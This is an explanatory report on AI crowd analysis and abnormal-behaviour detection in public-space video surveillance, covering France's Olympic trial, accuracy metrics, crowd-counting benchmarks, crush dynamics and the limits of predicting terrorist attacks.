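# AI crowd analysis and the prediction of terrorist attacks in public spaces: evidence and limits

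## What the systems are for and how their accuracy is measured

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that analyses camera images as they arrive and flags predefined events, without necessarily identifying anyone. Police forces, railways and city governments mostly use it with cameras they already own. They use it to estimate crowd density in a square, or to detect an unattended bag or someone walking into a closed tunnel. Some also hope it will help prevent terrorist attacks.

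Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, French officials argued that AI crowd-analysis software might prove decisive in stopping another bombing like the one at the 1996 Atlanta Games, or another truck attack like the one in Nice in 2016, according to Reuters' *How France plans to use AI to keep Paris 2024 safe* (2024). *Algorithmic Surveillance Takes the Stage at the Paris Olympics* (Laanstra-Corn and Sewell, 2024) quotes a stronger claim by Sacha Houlié, who chaired the law committee of the French National Assembly. He said that algorithms would have recognised the abnormal behaviour in Nice, "which would have prevented that attack". But even if software had picked the truck out of ordinary traffic, someone able to stop it would still have had to receive the alert in time.

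### From watching screens to a list of eight events

France first regulated security cameras in public streets in 1995. At that time, a camera could help stop an incident only if someone was watching the right screen, and the number of cameras grew much faster than the number of people watching them. The national railway, SNCF, now has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the committee that the French state set up to assess its trial of the software.

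After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments in the United States and Europe paid researchers to automate some surveillance. That work has continued. Between 2021 and 2024, a European programme called Prevent spent €13.3 million on software to spot abandoned objects and trace their owners by features such as the colour of their clothes. Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, bought automated surveillance systems before it was clear whether they were legal. In 2022 the national data protection authority, CNIL, concluded that only a specific law could authorise them. France enacted one on 19 May 2023 for a trial limited to sporting, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety.

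A decree of 28 August 2023 then named the eight events that the software may signal as possible signs of those dangers:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle entering, or present in, a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too high a density of people
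- the start of a fire

Officials drew the list from a risk analysis that the Olympic intelligence centre had made with 25 public and private bodies. The most critical risks in that analysis included lone attackers with firearms, intrusions, and crowds dense enough for an incident to set off a dangerous surge. They also included abandoned objects, largely because each suspicious one requires a bomb-disposal team and delays spectators. The list therefore covered more than terrorism. According to the Comité d’évaluation, the interior ministry required every supplier to detect intrusions, crowd movements and excessive density. Detecting weapons and abandoned objects, the two events most directly linked to an attack, was optional.

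The trial was due to end in March 2025, but lawmakers have extended it twice. The latest extension, in Article 50 of a 2026 security law known as RIPOST, runs to 2030. It also lets the authorities use the software around buildings and public places permanently exposed to such risks, for renewable periods of up to three months, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). La Quadrature is a campaign group that opposes the technology.

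### One image, from camera to response

The software can detect a suitcase standing alone on a station concourse only if the camera filming it is fixed and feeds the software. The camera has to be fixed because technicians mark out a detection zone on the picture, and the zone would cover the wrong stretch of floor if the camera turned or zoomed. SNCF could draw on 11,000 fixed cameras in the stations of the Paris region, but it paid for licences to analyse 300 at once.

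The image is sent to a server, where software looks for people and objects. The software learned from many short video clips that its makers had labelled as showing an event or not. In France, this training ended before the software was deployed at the station, so it does not improve with use. The software also works from a two-dimensional image of a three-dimensional space, so someone standing on a platform can appear to be on the track because their head and chest overlap the rails in the image.

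Analysis produces a score, such as an estimated number of people per square metre for a crowd or, for the suitcase, how closely it resembles luggage and how long it has been unattended. The system raises an alert only when the score passes a threshold that people choose. A bag might count as abandoned after a minute alone. For crowd density, French operators often asked for an alert when more than ten people were packed together at over five per square metre. Reuters reported that staff could set such limits by hand for each event, place or threat. The threshold is therefore both a technical setting and a decision about how much unnecessary checking staff will accept.

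An alert is a signal to a human operator that an event may be occurring. In the French system, it gives only the camera, the date and time, and the type of event, and does not outline an object such as a suitcase on the screen. The 2023 law limits the software to alerting operators. *Algorithmic detection of ‘abnormal events’ during the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games* (Bouadi and Lelieur, 2024) gives an English version of the law, under which an alert is "strictly limited to indicating the predetermined event" and cannot by itself justify a decision about anyone or a prosecution. CNIL tells the public that authorised staff check every alert before anyone acts on it.

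The operator looks, perhaps through neighbouring cameras, and may find the item's owner standing just outside the frame. If not, someone has to go and check in person. On the Paris metro, operators in a separate room made the first check and then called the security control room, where other staff decided whether to send a team.

Losses along this chain multiply. In an invented example, each of five steps succeeds nine times in ten: the right camera is connected, the software recognises the event, the score passes the threshold, the operator believes the alert, and the team arrives in time. If those chances are independent, the whole chain works 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. A test of the software alone therefore can't show how often the whole system would stop an event.

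### Measuring, flagging and forecasting

People who talk about "predicting attacks" with cameras tend to run together three tasks that have little in common beyond the word AI.

Crowd measurement systems estimate a crowd's density (the number of people per square metre) or its flow (the number crossing a line per unit of time, with their direction and speed). They can give stewards minutes of warning that a place is filling up dangerously. They could help prevent an attack only if the measurements changed before it began, which seems unlikely because people who don't know that an attack is coming move like any other crowd. Once the attack has begun and people start to run, the system may alert a control room within seconds. That could speed up the response and protect people further away.

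Flagging unusual behaviour means picking out one person, vehicle or object. The software can check for predefined events, as in France, or use anomaly detection, which learns what is usual in a scene and scores how far new images differ from it. To prevent an attack, it would have to distinguish a preparatory act from the same act done innocently, early enough for somebody to intervene. The warning would normally come seconds or minutes before the attack. It could come days or more before if the software detected hostile reconnaissance, in which an attacker visits a place to study it, but staff would have to recognise it as such.

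La Quadrature du Net and the Comité d'évaluation disagree about whether the French software analyses behaviour. La Quadrature says it does, in order to find "suspicious" people, while the committee says it only signals risky situations. The committee seems right in a narrow sense, since a rule such as "nobody in this tunnel" can be applied without defining suspicious behaviour. But walking against the flow is behaviour in any ordinary sense of the word, and Houlié defended the law by appealing to abnormal behaviour.

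Forecasting an attack means estimating where and when one is likely, before there is anything to film. Forecasts use records of earlier attacks and other data about places and groups, so cameras contribute little or nothing. The warning could come days or months ahead. To be useful, a forecast would have to be narrow enough for the police to act on, such as a district and a week rather than a whole country and a year. A needless forecast could tie up patrols for weeks, while a needless alert takes a minute of an operator's time.

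Success at one of these tasks is very weak evidence that a system will succeed at the others. For example, the fact that software can count a concert crowd to within a few per cent does not show that it can detect a gunman.

Attacks also differ in how much is visible beforehand. An explosive device left in a bag may be in view for minutes, although it looks like lost luggage. A vehicle looks like ordinary traffic until it leaves the road or enters a closed area, seconds before the attack. A firearm becomes visible when someone carries it openly or draws it, and a blade may not be visible until the attack has begun. A single figure for "attack detection" would average over these different situations.

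### What "99% accurate" can mean

Suppose a detector for abandoned bags examines 1,000 short video clips, five of which show an abandoned bag. The numbers here are invented.

| | Abandoned bag | No abandoned bag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| No alert | 1 | 986 | 987 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of examined cases in which the event occurs, is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Recall, the share of real events that the system detects, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The nine alerts in the second column are false alarms, or false positives, raised when the event they name is not occurring. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, is 9 out of 995, or about 0.9%. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 4 out of 13, or about 31%.

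Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of all cases that the detector gets right, which here is 990 out of 1,000 (4 correct alerts and 986 harmless clips correctly ignored). The detector is therefore 99% accurate, even though more than two thirds of its alerts are wrong. The nine false alarms are a small share of the 995 harmless clips but a large share of the 13 alerts. A detector that never raised an alert would miss every bag and still be 99.5% accurate, because it would be right about all 995 harmless clips.

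Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a lower threshold, the detector might catch all five bags but raise 40 false alarms, giving 100% recall and 11% precision. With a higher one, it might catch two bags and raise one false alarm. Precision then rises to 67% and everyday accuracy to 99.6%, even though the detector misses three of the five bags.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 5 real events and 995 harmless clips in the table form 4,975 such pairs. If the detector behaves as described at all three thresholds, harmless clips can outscore real events in at most 60 of these pairs, so the AUC is about 0.99. This is an excellent score, even though most of the detector's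 alerts were wrong at the original threshold.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, while AUC doesn't. If 100 of the 1,000 clips showed abandoned bags, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the detector would find 80 of the bags and raise about eight false alarms. Its precision would rise from 31% to 91%. A test collection with many events will therefore overstate the precision of a system meant for a station where events are rare. Attacks are far rarer than abandoned bags, which lowers precision much further.

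A false-positive rate also means little until the supplier explains what counts as a case. Live video is continuous, unlike a set of 1,000 clips. Software that scored 300 camera streams once a second would examine about 26 million cases a day and, at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, produce more than 230,000 false alarms.

In real trials, an alert can be correct without being useful, because it gives staff no reason to act. The Comité d’évaluation gives the example of software that correctly detects a maintenance worker in a forbidden zone, when nobody needs to respond. Counting only correct alerts, without checking whether they were useful, can make a system look much better than it seems to the person monitoring it.

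The "no alert" row of the table is also hard to fill in. Operators can check the alerts they receive, but to count the misses somebody must watch all the footage that produced no alert, and the French operators rarely had the staff for that. They could usually estimate precision but could seldom estimate recall. Recall is even harder to measure for attacks, because a trial will almost certainly contain none, which makes the denominator zero. Staging events partly solves this problem. The Comité d’évaluation had wanted operators to leave bags and enter closed areas on purpose, to test whether the software detected these events.

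## Measuring crowd density and movement

Software estimates crowd density by dividing the number of people in part of an image by the area of ground that part covers. Counting the people is harder than measuring the area, which technicians can work out by matching a few fixed points in the image to a map or satellite view.

### Boxes, density maps and head points

The most obvious way to count people is to detect each one. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, draws a box or outline around each person it recognises, and the number of boxes or outlines is the count. This works well when people stand apart, but in a packed crowd each body hides much of the next, so the network misses people or merges several into one outline.

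A density map gets round this by never separating people at all. Annotators mark each head in the training photographs with a dot. A program then replaces every dot with a Gaussian, a small smooth bump whose values add up to one. If the heads are at positions x₁ to x_N, the map is

D(x) = G(x − x₁) + G(x − x₂) + … + G(x − x_N), where G(x) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−|x|² / 2σ²)

and σ sets the width of each bump. Adding up the map over any area A gives the number of people in it:

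count in A = sum of D(x) over all pixels x in A

The network learns to predict the density map D from the photograph alone. If the values of D over a stretch of platform add up to 37.4, the estimate is about 37 people, with anyone on the boundary counted partly inside. *CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026) gives 15 pixels as the conventional σ, the width of the blur around each head, for one widely used set of street scenes. For dense crowds, researchers often vary this width with the distance between neighbouring heads.

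Head-point counters output coordinates for each predicted head, with a confidence score, and count the points that score above a threshold. In training, an algorithm pairs each annotated head with one predicted point and treats the leftover points as mistakes, so the network learns to mark each person once. Unlike a density map, the output gives individual positions that software can follow from one frame to the next.

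Researchers usually score all these counters by mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the estimated count and the true one over N images:

MAE = (1/N) × sum of |estimated count − true count|

The choice of method matters most in very dense crowds. AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026), in *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, compared three counters on video of the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, much of it filmed steeply from above. None of the three had trained on Hajj footage. Their mean absolute errors, in people per frame, were:

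| People in the frame | Boxes (YOLO-World) | Outlines (SAM3Count) | Head points (APGCC) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 100 | 30 | 16 | 136 |
| 100 to 300 | 100 | 62 | 184 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 305 | 308 | 115 |
| About 1,700 | 1,699 | 1,698 | 392 |

In the densest video, the box and outline counters detected almost no one. Even with that video excluded, the outline counter's total tended to fall as the crowd grew (correlation −0.89) because more outlines merged. A control room that relied on it could have concluded that a square was emptying while it was filling up.

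The head-point counter did better in dense crowds but counted about twice as many people overall as the annotators did. Some of the excess may be real people, since the annotators left out anyone partly hidden. But an error of 392 in a crowd of 1,700 is too large for crowd management, and AlYabis and colleagues don't think any of the three methods is ready for use at that density.

### Scores on the standard test sets

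Counters do much better on photographs like those they trained on. ShanghaiTech A contains internet photographs of dense crowds, ShanghaiTech B shows busy shopping streets, and UCF-QNRF contains web photographs of larger crowds. Hasan and Peng (2026) retrained two older density-map networks, MCNN and CSRNet, and the table gives the scores they report in *CrowdCC*. In the last column, the two ShanghaiTech scores come from Farazi and colleagues, and the UCF-QNRF score comes from Hasan and Peng.

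| Test set | Average people per image | MCNN (2016) | CSRNet (2018) | Strong 2025 model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ShanghaiTech A | 433 | 99.4 | 67.4 | 47.8 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 124 | 18.3 | 11.4 | 5.9 |
| UCF-QNRF | 719 | 177.8 | 95.8 | 76.9 |

The recent errors are about 11% of the average crowd size on ShanghaiTech A and UCF-QNRF, and about 5% on ShanghaiTech B. Progress on ShanghaiTech A seems to have slowed, since a 2024 model had already reached an error of 47.4.

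Accuracy has continued to improve on NWPU-Crowd, whose images show between 0 and 20,033 people. Wang (2026), in *DCA-MoE*, reports an error of 31.7 on the dataset's 500 validation images, compared with 77.4 for P2PNet, a head-point counter from 2021. Wang chose which version of the network to report by its score on those same images, which makes the error look somewhat lower than it would on new images. The network also did well on a few pictures without people, estimating 0.7 people in rows of flowers and none in an empty classroom.

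A new camera is a harder test than any of these, because its images may look unlike the training photographs. Farazi and colleagues tested a P2PNet trained only on the dense crowds of ShanghaiTech A on the street scenes of ShanghaiTech B. Its error was 21.9, compared with 8.0 for a P2PNet that Hasan and Peng trained on such street scenes. The two teams processed the images differently, but that probably explains little of the gap, because their results for ShanghaiTech A were close (61.3 and 57.8). A supplier's score on a public test set is therefore weak evidence of how well its software will count people in a particular station.

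General-purpose AI models that answer questions about images can also count people, though less accurately than specialist networks in the tests so far. Farazi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, on crowd photographs. Its error on ShanghaiTech A was 70, about the same as a specialist network some 9,000 times smaller. When it also received P2PNet's count as printed digits, its error over four test sets fell from 82 to 63, lower than P2PNet's own 84. Larger current models may do better.

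### Hidden people, darkness and rain

Hasan and Peng also degraded the test photographs in 23 ways, each at three strengths, and measured how much the error of 26 models rose. Blurring the distant part of the image roughly doubled the error. Haze raised it by 84%, and random sensor noise, which is common in dim light, raised it by 82%. The average increase across rain, snow, haze and shadow was about 46%.

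Blocking part of the view, cropping it or shifting the viewpoint raised the error by only 25%. This understates the problem for anyone managing a crowd, because Hasan and Peng removed hidden heads from the correct count. A model that missed 50 people behind a banner was not penalised, even though a steward relying on it would have 50 more people in the square than the screen showed.

The errors also tend to be undercounts, which are more dangerous than overcounts. In the four head-point models that Hasan and Peng examined more closely, degraded images mostly caused missed heads and seldom caused false detections. Since they added the effects artificially and one at a time, it's unclear how accurate the models would be with a real camera on a rainy night.

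Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested crowd counting in the dark in *Multi-Modal Hyper-Graph Fusion for Low-Light Crowd Counting*. When they darkened the ShanghaiTech A images, CSRNet's error was 252, nearly four times its daylight figure, while several newer counters stayed below 60. They then collected real night photographs of concerts, fireworks and evening gatherings, with an average of 58 people in each. Their own network had the lowest error on these, 12.2, or about a fifth of the average crowd. The other ten networks had errors between 15 and 37. The results on real photographs probably deserve more weight because those pictures combine glare and deep shadow, although the test used only 80 of them.

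Rain and darkness can also make a crowd model detect people who aren't there. In examples from *ANTHROPOS-V* (2025), raindrops led a model to infer bodies in the distance, and in the dark it mistook a tree between two people for a third person.

Camera height partly determines which errors dominate. When the camera is low, the front rows hide everyone behind them. A camera high above the square separates the heads, but each head covers fewer pixels, and the body shape that box detectors rely on largely disappears. This is one reason the box counter did so badly on the Hajj videos.

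### From counts to flow

Optical flow measures crowd movement by comparing successive video frames and estimating how far each small patch of the picture has shifted. Converting the shift from pixels to metres and dividing it by the time between frames gives a velocity. The software doesn't have to pick out individuals, so the method still works when people are too tightly packed to separate. It also picks up waving flags and drifting balloons, which someone has to mask out.

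Tracking software detects individual people or heads and links each one to the most likely match in the next frame. This produces a path for each person, showing who turned back or stopped. The software loses the path when something hides the person, and it can swap the paths of two people who cross close together.

Density and speed together give the crowd flow:

flow = density × speed × width

In an invented example, a crowd with a density of two people per square metre walks at one metre per second through a passage four metres wide. The flow is 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 people per second. If the density doubles to four people per square metre and the speed falls to 0.4 metres per second, the flow drops to 4 × 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 people per second, so fewer people get through each second even though the passage holds twice as many.

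If eight people still arrive every second, 96 more accumulate each minute. On 100 square metres of ground in front of the passage, density would rise by almost one person per square metre every minute. Because congestion causes more congestion in this way, *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (Johansson, Helbing and colleagues, 2008) recommends running walkways well below their maximum capacity. Software can give useful warning of a crush because the build-up takes minutes and shows in the measurements.

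### Crowd pressure at the Hajj

On 12 January 2006, a deadly crush began in front of the Jamarat Bridge in Mina, near Mecca. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* (2007), Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen analysed 45 minutes of video from a camera above the approach. Their software extracted more than 30 million pairs of positions and velocities from an area of 20 by 14 metres.

The pilgrims moved smoothly until about 11:53. The flow then fell below 0.8 people per second for each metre of width, and waves of stopping and starting travelled back through the crowd. At 12:19 people were so close together that the crowd began to push them in all directions, which Helbing and colleagues call crowd turbulence. Some stumbled, and those behind couldn't stop. The accident began about ten minutes after the turbulence did.

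Local density exceeded ten people per square metre in places, yet the crowd never came to a complete halt, as a traffic jam would. Helbing and colleagues concluded that density alone doesn't show precisely where or when a crowd becomes critical. They proposed a measure that they call "pressure":

crowd pressure = density × variance of velocity

The variance is the average squared difference between the local velocities and their mean. A dense crowd that walks forward in step has a variance close to zero and so almost no crowd pressure. Suppose instead that there are six people per square metre and that local velocities typically differ from the mean by six centimetres per second. Crowd pressure is then 6 × 0.06², or about 0.022 per second squared. In Mina, turbulence began when it passed 0.02. Differences that small are easy to miss on a monitor, and Helbing and colleagues say that watching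 live video is a poor way to recognise critical conditions. (Crowd pressure isn't the physical force on people's chests, although they expect the two to rise together.)

An automatic system using these measures could have given about ten minutes' warning from crowd pressure, and more than thirty from the fall in flow. But the researchers found both thresholds after the event, in footage of one disaster. They compared it only with video of the same place in 2005, when crowd pressure stayed lower and no accident occurred. The crowd pressure threshold of 0.02 also depends on the radius over which the software averages its measurements, so a system with a different radius can't use the same value.

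The Saudi authorities introduced automated counting for the next Hajj, which passed safely. They also made the routes one-way, gave groups of pilgrims timetables and rebuilt parts of the site. It is unclear how much the counting contributed, but I suspect it helped less than the one-way routes.

### Oscillations at San Fermín

Researchers can't safely create very dense crowds, so they study ones that form anyway. The San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, opens every July with more than 5,000 people in a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the opening ceremony from balconies in four different years for their study *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (*Nature*, 2025). They measured density by detecting heads, and measured velocity with a technique from fluid physics that is similar to optical flow.

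The average density rose steadily to almost six people per square metre, with up to nine in places. When the average passed about four, roughly half an hour before the opening, the crowd began to oscillate. Groups of hundreds moved together along roughly circular paths, completing a circuit about every 18 seconds. No music or signal set the rhythm, and Gu and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate pushing. Such a group can weigh more than ten tonnes, which makes its movement dangerous to anyone against a wall. When a security team later split the crowd in two, each half oscillated faster, so the period seems to depend on how much room the crowd has.

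Gu and colleagues found the same circling motion in video of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, Germany, where a crush killed 21 people. They argue that such crowds are periodic, not turbulent. That conflicts with the description from Mina, but they didn't reanalyse the Mina footage. The two descriptions could both be right, since the Mina pilgrims were walking towards a bridge while the crowd in Pamplona was standing in a closed square. The cause of the circling is also unsettled. A simulation in *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) produces it, with a period of about 12 seconds, from a simple link between the movements of people's legs and bodies.

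The proposal is to monitor live video for the oscillation, which becomes detectable while people are still moving by less than a body's width. The software doesn't need to detect or track individuals. Gu and colleagues haven't tested this as a live alarm, though, and the Pamplona crowd oscillated in every year they filmed, yet none of those ceremonies ended in a disaster. Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* calls the festival a "happy counterexample" to the Love Parade. An alarm at the start of the oscillation would warn staff that a crush had become possible, but they would still have to judge how likely it was.

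The figure of four is an average over the whole area, while the French operators' usual limit of five applied to small clusters. As a rule of thumb, Helbing and colleagues put the highest local densities at about twice the average. A cluster could therefore reach five when the square averaged only two and a half, so in principle the French limit could trigger a warning before any oscillation began.

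### Phones and map searches

Phone data can cover a whole district, while cameras count only the people in view. A map app's operator can count the users whose location falls inside an area, and Wi-Fi access points can count nearby devices from the signals that phones send when they look for a network. Both methods count devices, so they may count a person with two phones twice and will miss a person with none. Many phones also change their Wi-Fi identifier regularly, which can make one phone look like several. Such data are better for detecting when a place is unusually busy than for measuring people per square metre.

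Map searches can give earlier warning, because many people look up a route before they leave. In *Early Warning of Human Crowds Based on Query Data from Baidu Map*, Zhou, Pei and Wu (2016) studied the crush that killed 36 people on the Bund, Shanghai's riverfront, on New Year's Eve 2014. All three worked at Baidu, whose map app had more than 70% of the Chinese market.

Researchers counted the hourly searches for destinations on the Bund and, separately, the app's users who were there. On about 80% of days in 2014, searches peaked at least an hour before the number of users did. The researchers set a warning line a chosen number of standard deviations above the average daily peak over a year, calculated on a logarithmic scale. On the night of the crush, searches crossed this line between one and three hours before the number of users became exceptional. That would have been enough time to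 close a metro station or send more police.

However, the researchers designed the method after the disaster and tested it on events they already knew about. At six sites, they report the usual trade-off between false warnings and misses. They predicted unusually large numbers of app users, but didn't test whether the method could tell a dangerous crowd from a merely large one. Their other examples include a football match, concerts and a public holiday. Most organisers already know that a football match will draw a crowd, so the method would help most with gatherings that nobody has planned or ticketed.

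### Why a crush is measurable and an attack isn't

*Saving Human Lives* (2014) points out that people die in crowd disasters although "typically nobody wants to harm anybody". The danger in a crush comes from density, blocked flow and the forces between bodies, and cameras can measure the first two directly. When these measurements get worse, the danger is usually growing, and stewards can reduce it by closing an entrance or opening an exit. The project described in LSE's *Could this tech save lives?* (2025), which involves Greater Manchester Police, therefore aims to predict crushes.

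Measurements of crowd density and flow can't detect a person's intention to attack. In a square of 5,000 people, one attacker adds 0.02% to the count, far less than the error of any counter described above. More accurate counting wouldn't help, because even a perfect count would include the attacker as one more visitor, and everyone else moves as usual until the attack starts.

Once people start to run, optical flow software can show control room staff where they are heading and whether an exit is about to jam. It would register much the same movement whether people were running from an attack or from a harmless bang.

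Before an attack, crowd density shows only how many people the attack could reach. That can help the police decide where to put barriers and medical teams, or when to stop letting people in. But a reading of five people per square metre would be the same whether or not somebody in the crowd was planning an attack.

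## Detecting abnormal behaviour in video

Anomaly detection is meant to find a person, vehicle or group behaving differently from the rest, which a crowd count does not show. Some systems learn only from footage in which nothing unusual happens. Others learn from examples or descriptions of particular events, such as fights, and score how closely new footage resembles them. Researchers call both kinds "video anomaly detection", although the name strictly fits only the first.

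### Forces between imaginary particles

*Abnormal Crowd Behavior Detection Using Social Force Model* (Mehran, Oyama and Shah, 2009) describes an early method for analysing dense crowds without tracking individuals. The method places a grid of imaginary particles over the video and moves them with the optical flow. It uses a model of walking in which each person accelerates towards a desired velocity while other people push them off course. The flow at a particle's position represents its desired velocity, and the average flow around it represents its actual velocity. The method treats any acceleration that the difference between these velocities doesn't explain as an interaction force.

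The software learned from normal footage which patterns of force usually occur together in small patches of the picture. It then scored new footage by how improbable its patterns were. On staged videos of people walking around and then suddenly running away, the AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.84 when the software used optical flow alone. But nearly everyone in those videos flees at once, and the forces change only when they start to run, whereas one person standing still would hardly affect the forces.

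### Rebuilding the picture, or predicting the next one

Reconstruction methods also train on normal footage only. A neural network compresses each frame into a short code and rebuilds the picture from that code. The anomaly score is the size of the error:

score = √[(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values of the real frame and x̂₁ to x̂ₙ are those of the rebuilt frame. A network trained only on footage of pedestrians should rebuild a bicycle badly, which gives a high score. But a network that is good at compressing pictures in general may rebuild the bicycle well, which keeps the score low.

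Liu, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection*, changed the task so that copying the input is no longer enough. Their network receives a few consecutive frames and predicts the next one, and the score depends on how far the real frame differs from the prediction. Someone who breaks into a run ends up ahead of the predicted position, which affects the score even if they are only running for a train.

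### Body pose

Networks that work on pixels learn clothing, lighting and background along with behaviour, so an unusual coat can raise the anomaly score. Pose methods discard these details by using separate software to locate 17 or 18 joints on each person and giving the detector only the joints' coordinates over time.

*VQ-VAD* (Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that cuts a sequence of poses into short pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 1,024 movements learned from normal footage. The network then rebuilds the sequence from these movements. The score is the same error as above, but measured on joint coordinates instead of pixels. A punch should match none of the learned movements well, so its error should be high.

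The detector scores each person and gives the frame the highest score, so false alarms become more likely as a crowd grows. If each person independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, a frame with 100 people will exceed it about 63% of the time. Pose data also leave out objects, so the detector can't tell a person carrying a weapon from one carrying an umbrella.

The method has an AUC of 0.806 on ShanghaiTech Campus, a set of videos from 13 university cameras (not the crowd photographs in the previous section). Rashvand and colleagues list AUCs of 0.704 for an early reconstruction network by Hasan and colleagues (2016), 0.728 for the frame predictor and 0.859 for the best pose method.

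### Learning from clips with one label each

Normal footage is easy to collect, but a detector trained only on it can flag a robbery as unusual without being able to identify it as a robbery. Marking the exact frames of every robbery would take too long. In *Real-World Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) reduced this work by using weakly supervised learning. They collected 1,900 surveillance videos, now known as UCF-Crime, and labelled each training video only as normal or abnormal.

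The software divides every video into 32 segments and scores each one between 0 and 1. An abnormal video must contain at least one abnormal segment, and a normal video contains none. Training therefore compares only the highest-scoring segment of each:

penalty = max(0, 1 − highest score in the abnormal video + highest score in the normal video)

The penalty disappears only when the first score is 1 and the second is 0. Over many pairs of videos, the network learns which segments account for the label, although nobody has marked them. But if most of the robberies take place in shops, it may also learn to give higher scores to shop interiors. *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Chen, Nan and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing detectors rely on such background cues.

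### Comparing video with words

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, and researchers now use them to detect abnormal behaviour without further training. In LAVAD (Zanella and colleagues, 2024), one model captions the frames, and a second summarises the captions over time and scores how abnormal the scene is.

A faster approach skips writing descriptions of the video. It uses an encoder, a network that turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to a clip and a sentence that describes it. *NOVA* (Yin, Kao and colleagues, 2026) and *VIDE* (Nguetche, Belal and colleagues, 2026) compare each clip with sentences about normal scenes and about a fixed list of anomalies. A clip's score rises as it becomes less like the normal descriptions and more like those of an anomaly, such as a fight. An ordinary scene may match none of the "normal" sentences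 well, which raises the score of the whole video. *VIDE* therefore estimates what is normal in each video from its lowest-scoring clips, and shifts the point of comparison part of the way towards that estimate. On 240 test videos, it needed 1.1 hours of computing on a graphics processor, compared with about ten for LAVAD.

These methods tend to flag too many clips, since normal clips often resemble descriptions of anomalies. Models that answer questions about a clip seem to flag too few. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether clips of one to three seconds showed anything abnormal. On ShanghaiTech Campus, its recall was never above 18% with any wording that didn't name the types of anomaly to look for. Naming them raised recall to 53% at best, with a precision of 81%. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large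 Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes a bias towards answering "normal".

That paper's remedy is a dialogue in which one model describes the video and a second asks follow-up questions about possible crimes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also a small model, and larger current models may well miss less.

### Benchmark results

The table gives AUCs that Nguetche and colleagues compiled for UCF-Crime and for XD-Violence, which mixes real violence with film scenes. The weakly supervised detector by D'Amicantonio and colleagues (2025) has the highest AUC on UCF-Crime.

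| Detector | Method | Trained on the set's own videos | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hasan and colleagues, 2016 | Reconstruction | Yes | 0.512 | – |
| Sultani and colleagues, 2018 | Weakly supervised | Yes | 0.779 | – |
| D'Amicantonio and colleagues, 2025 | Weakly supervised | Yes | 0.916 | 0.945 |
| Zanella and colleagues, 2024 | Captions | No | 0.803 | 0.854 |
| Yin and colleagues, 2026 | Comparison with sentences | No | 0.899 | 0.951 |
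| Nguetche and colleagues, 2026 | Comparison with sentences | No | 0.903 | 0.959 |

Progress has been fast, but AUC scores overstate how well the detectors perform. Nguetche and colleagues report that their own detector has an AUC of 0.903 on UCF-Crime but an average precision (precision averaged over the full range of recall) of only 43%.

A second problem concerns what the AUC compares. Researchers usually pool the frames of all test videos and ask how often an abnormal frame outscores a normal one. Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, split this figure into two parts:

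pooled AUC = w × AUC within videos + (1 − w) × AUC between videos

The weight w is the share of abnormal–normal frame pairs in which both frames come from the same video. On UCF-Crime, w is 0.39%. Improving from random guessing to perfect performance within each video would therefore add at most 0.002 to the pooled score, if the rest stayed the same.

Song and Lee trained simple classifiers that give every frame of a video the same score. Such a classifier can't show an operator when to look, yet the best ones reached pooled AUCs of 0.814 on UCF-Crime and 0.972 on ShanghaiTech Campus. LAVAD's pooled AUC on UCF-Crime is 0.803, but its AUC within videos is 0.618. Some detectors do find the right moment, including one that follows people's paths and scored 0.916 within the ShanghaiTech videos, higher than its pooled 0.886. A buyer can't distinguish the two kinds of detector from the pooled figure,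 which is usually the only one published. Of 113 papers that Song and Lee surveyed, ten gave an AUC averaged over individual videos.

### What counts as abnormal

The anomalies labelled in the test sets are mostly unusual everyday events and visible crimes. In the two UCSD sets, which show a pedestrian walkway, they are bicycles, carts and other things that aren't pedestrians. In Avenue, filmed on a campus, they include running and throwing. HuVAD, recorded by seven security cameras in a real community space, has labels for actions such as falling, lying down, raising hands, punching and strangling. UCF-Crime covers 13 kinds of event, including fights, robberies, road accidents, shootings and explosions. *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (2026) describes the scenes in UBnormal as computer animations.

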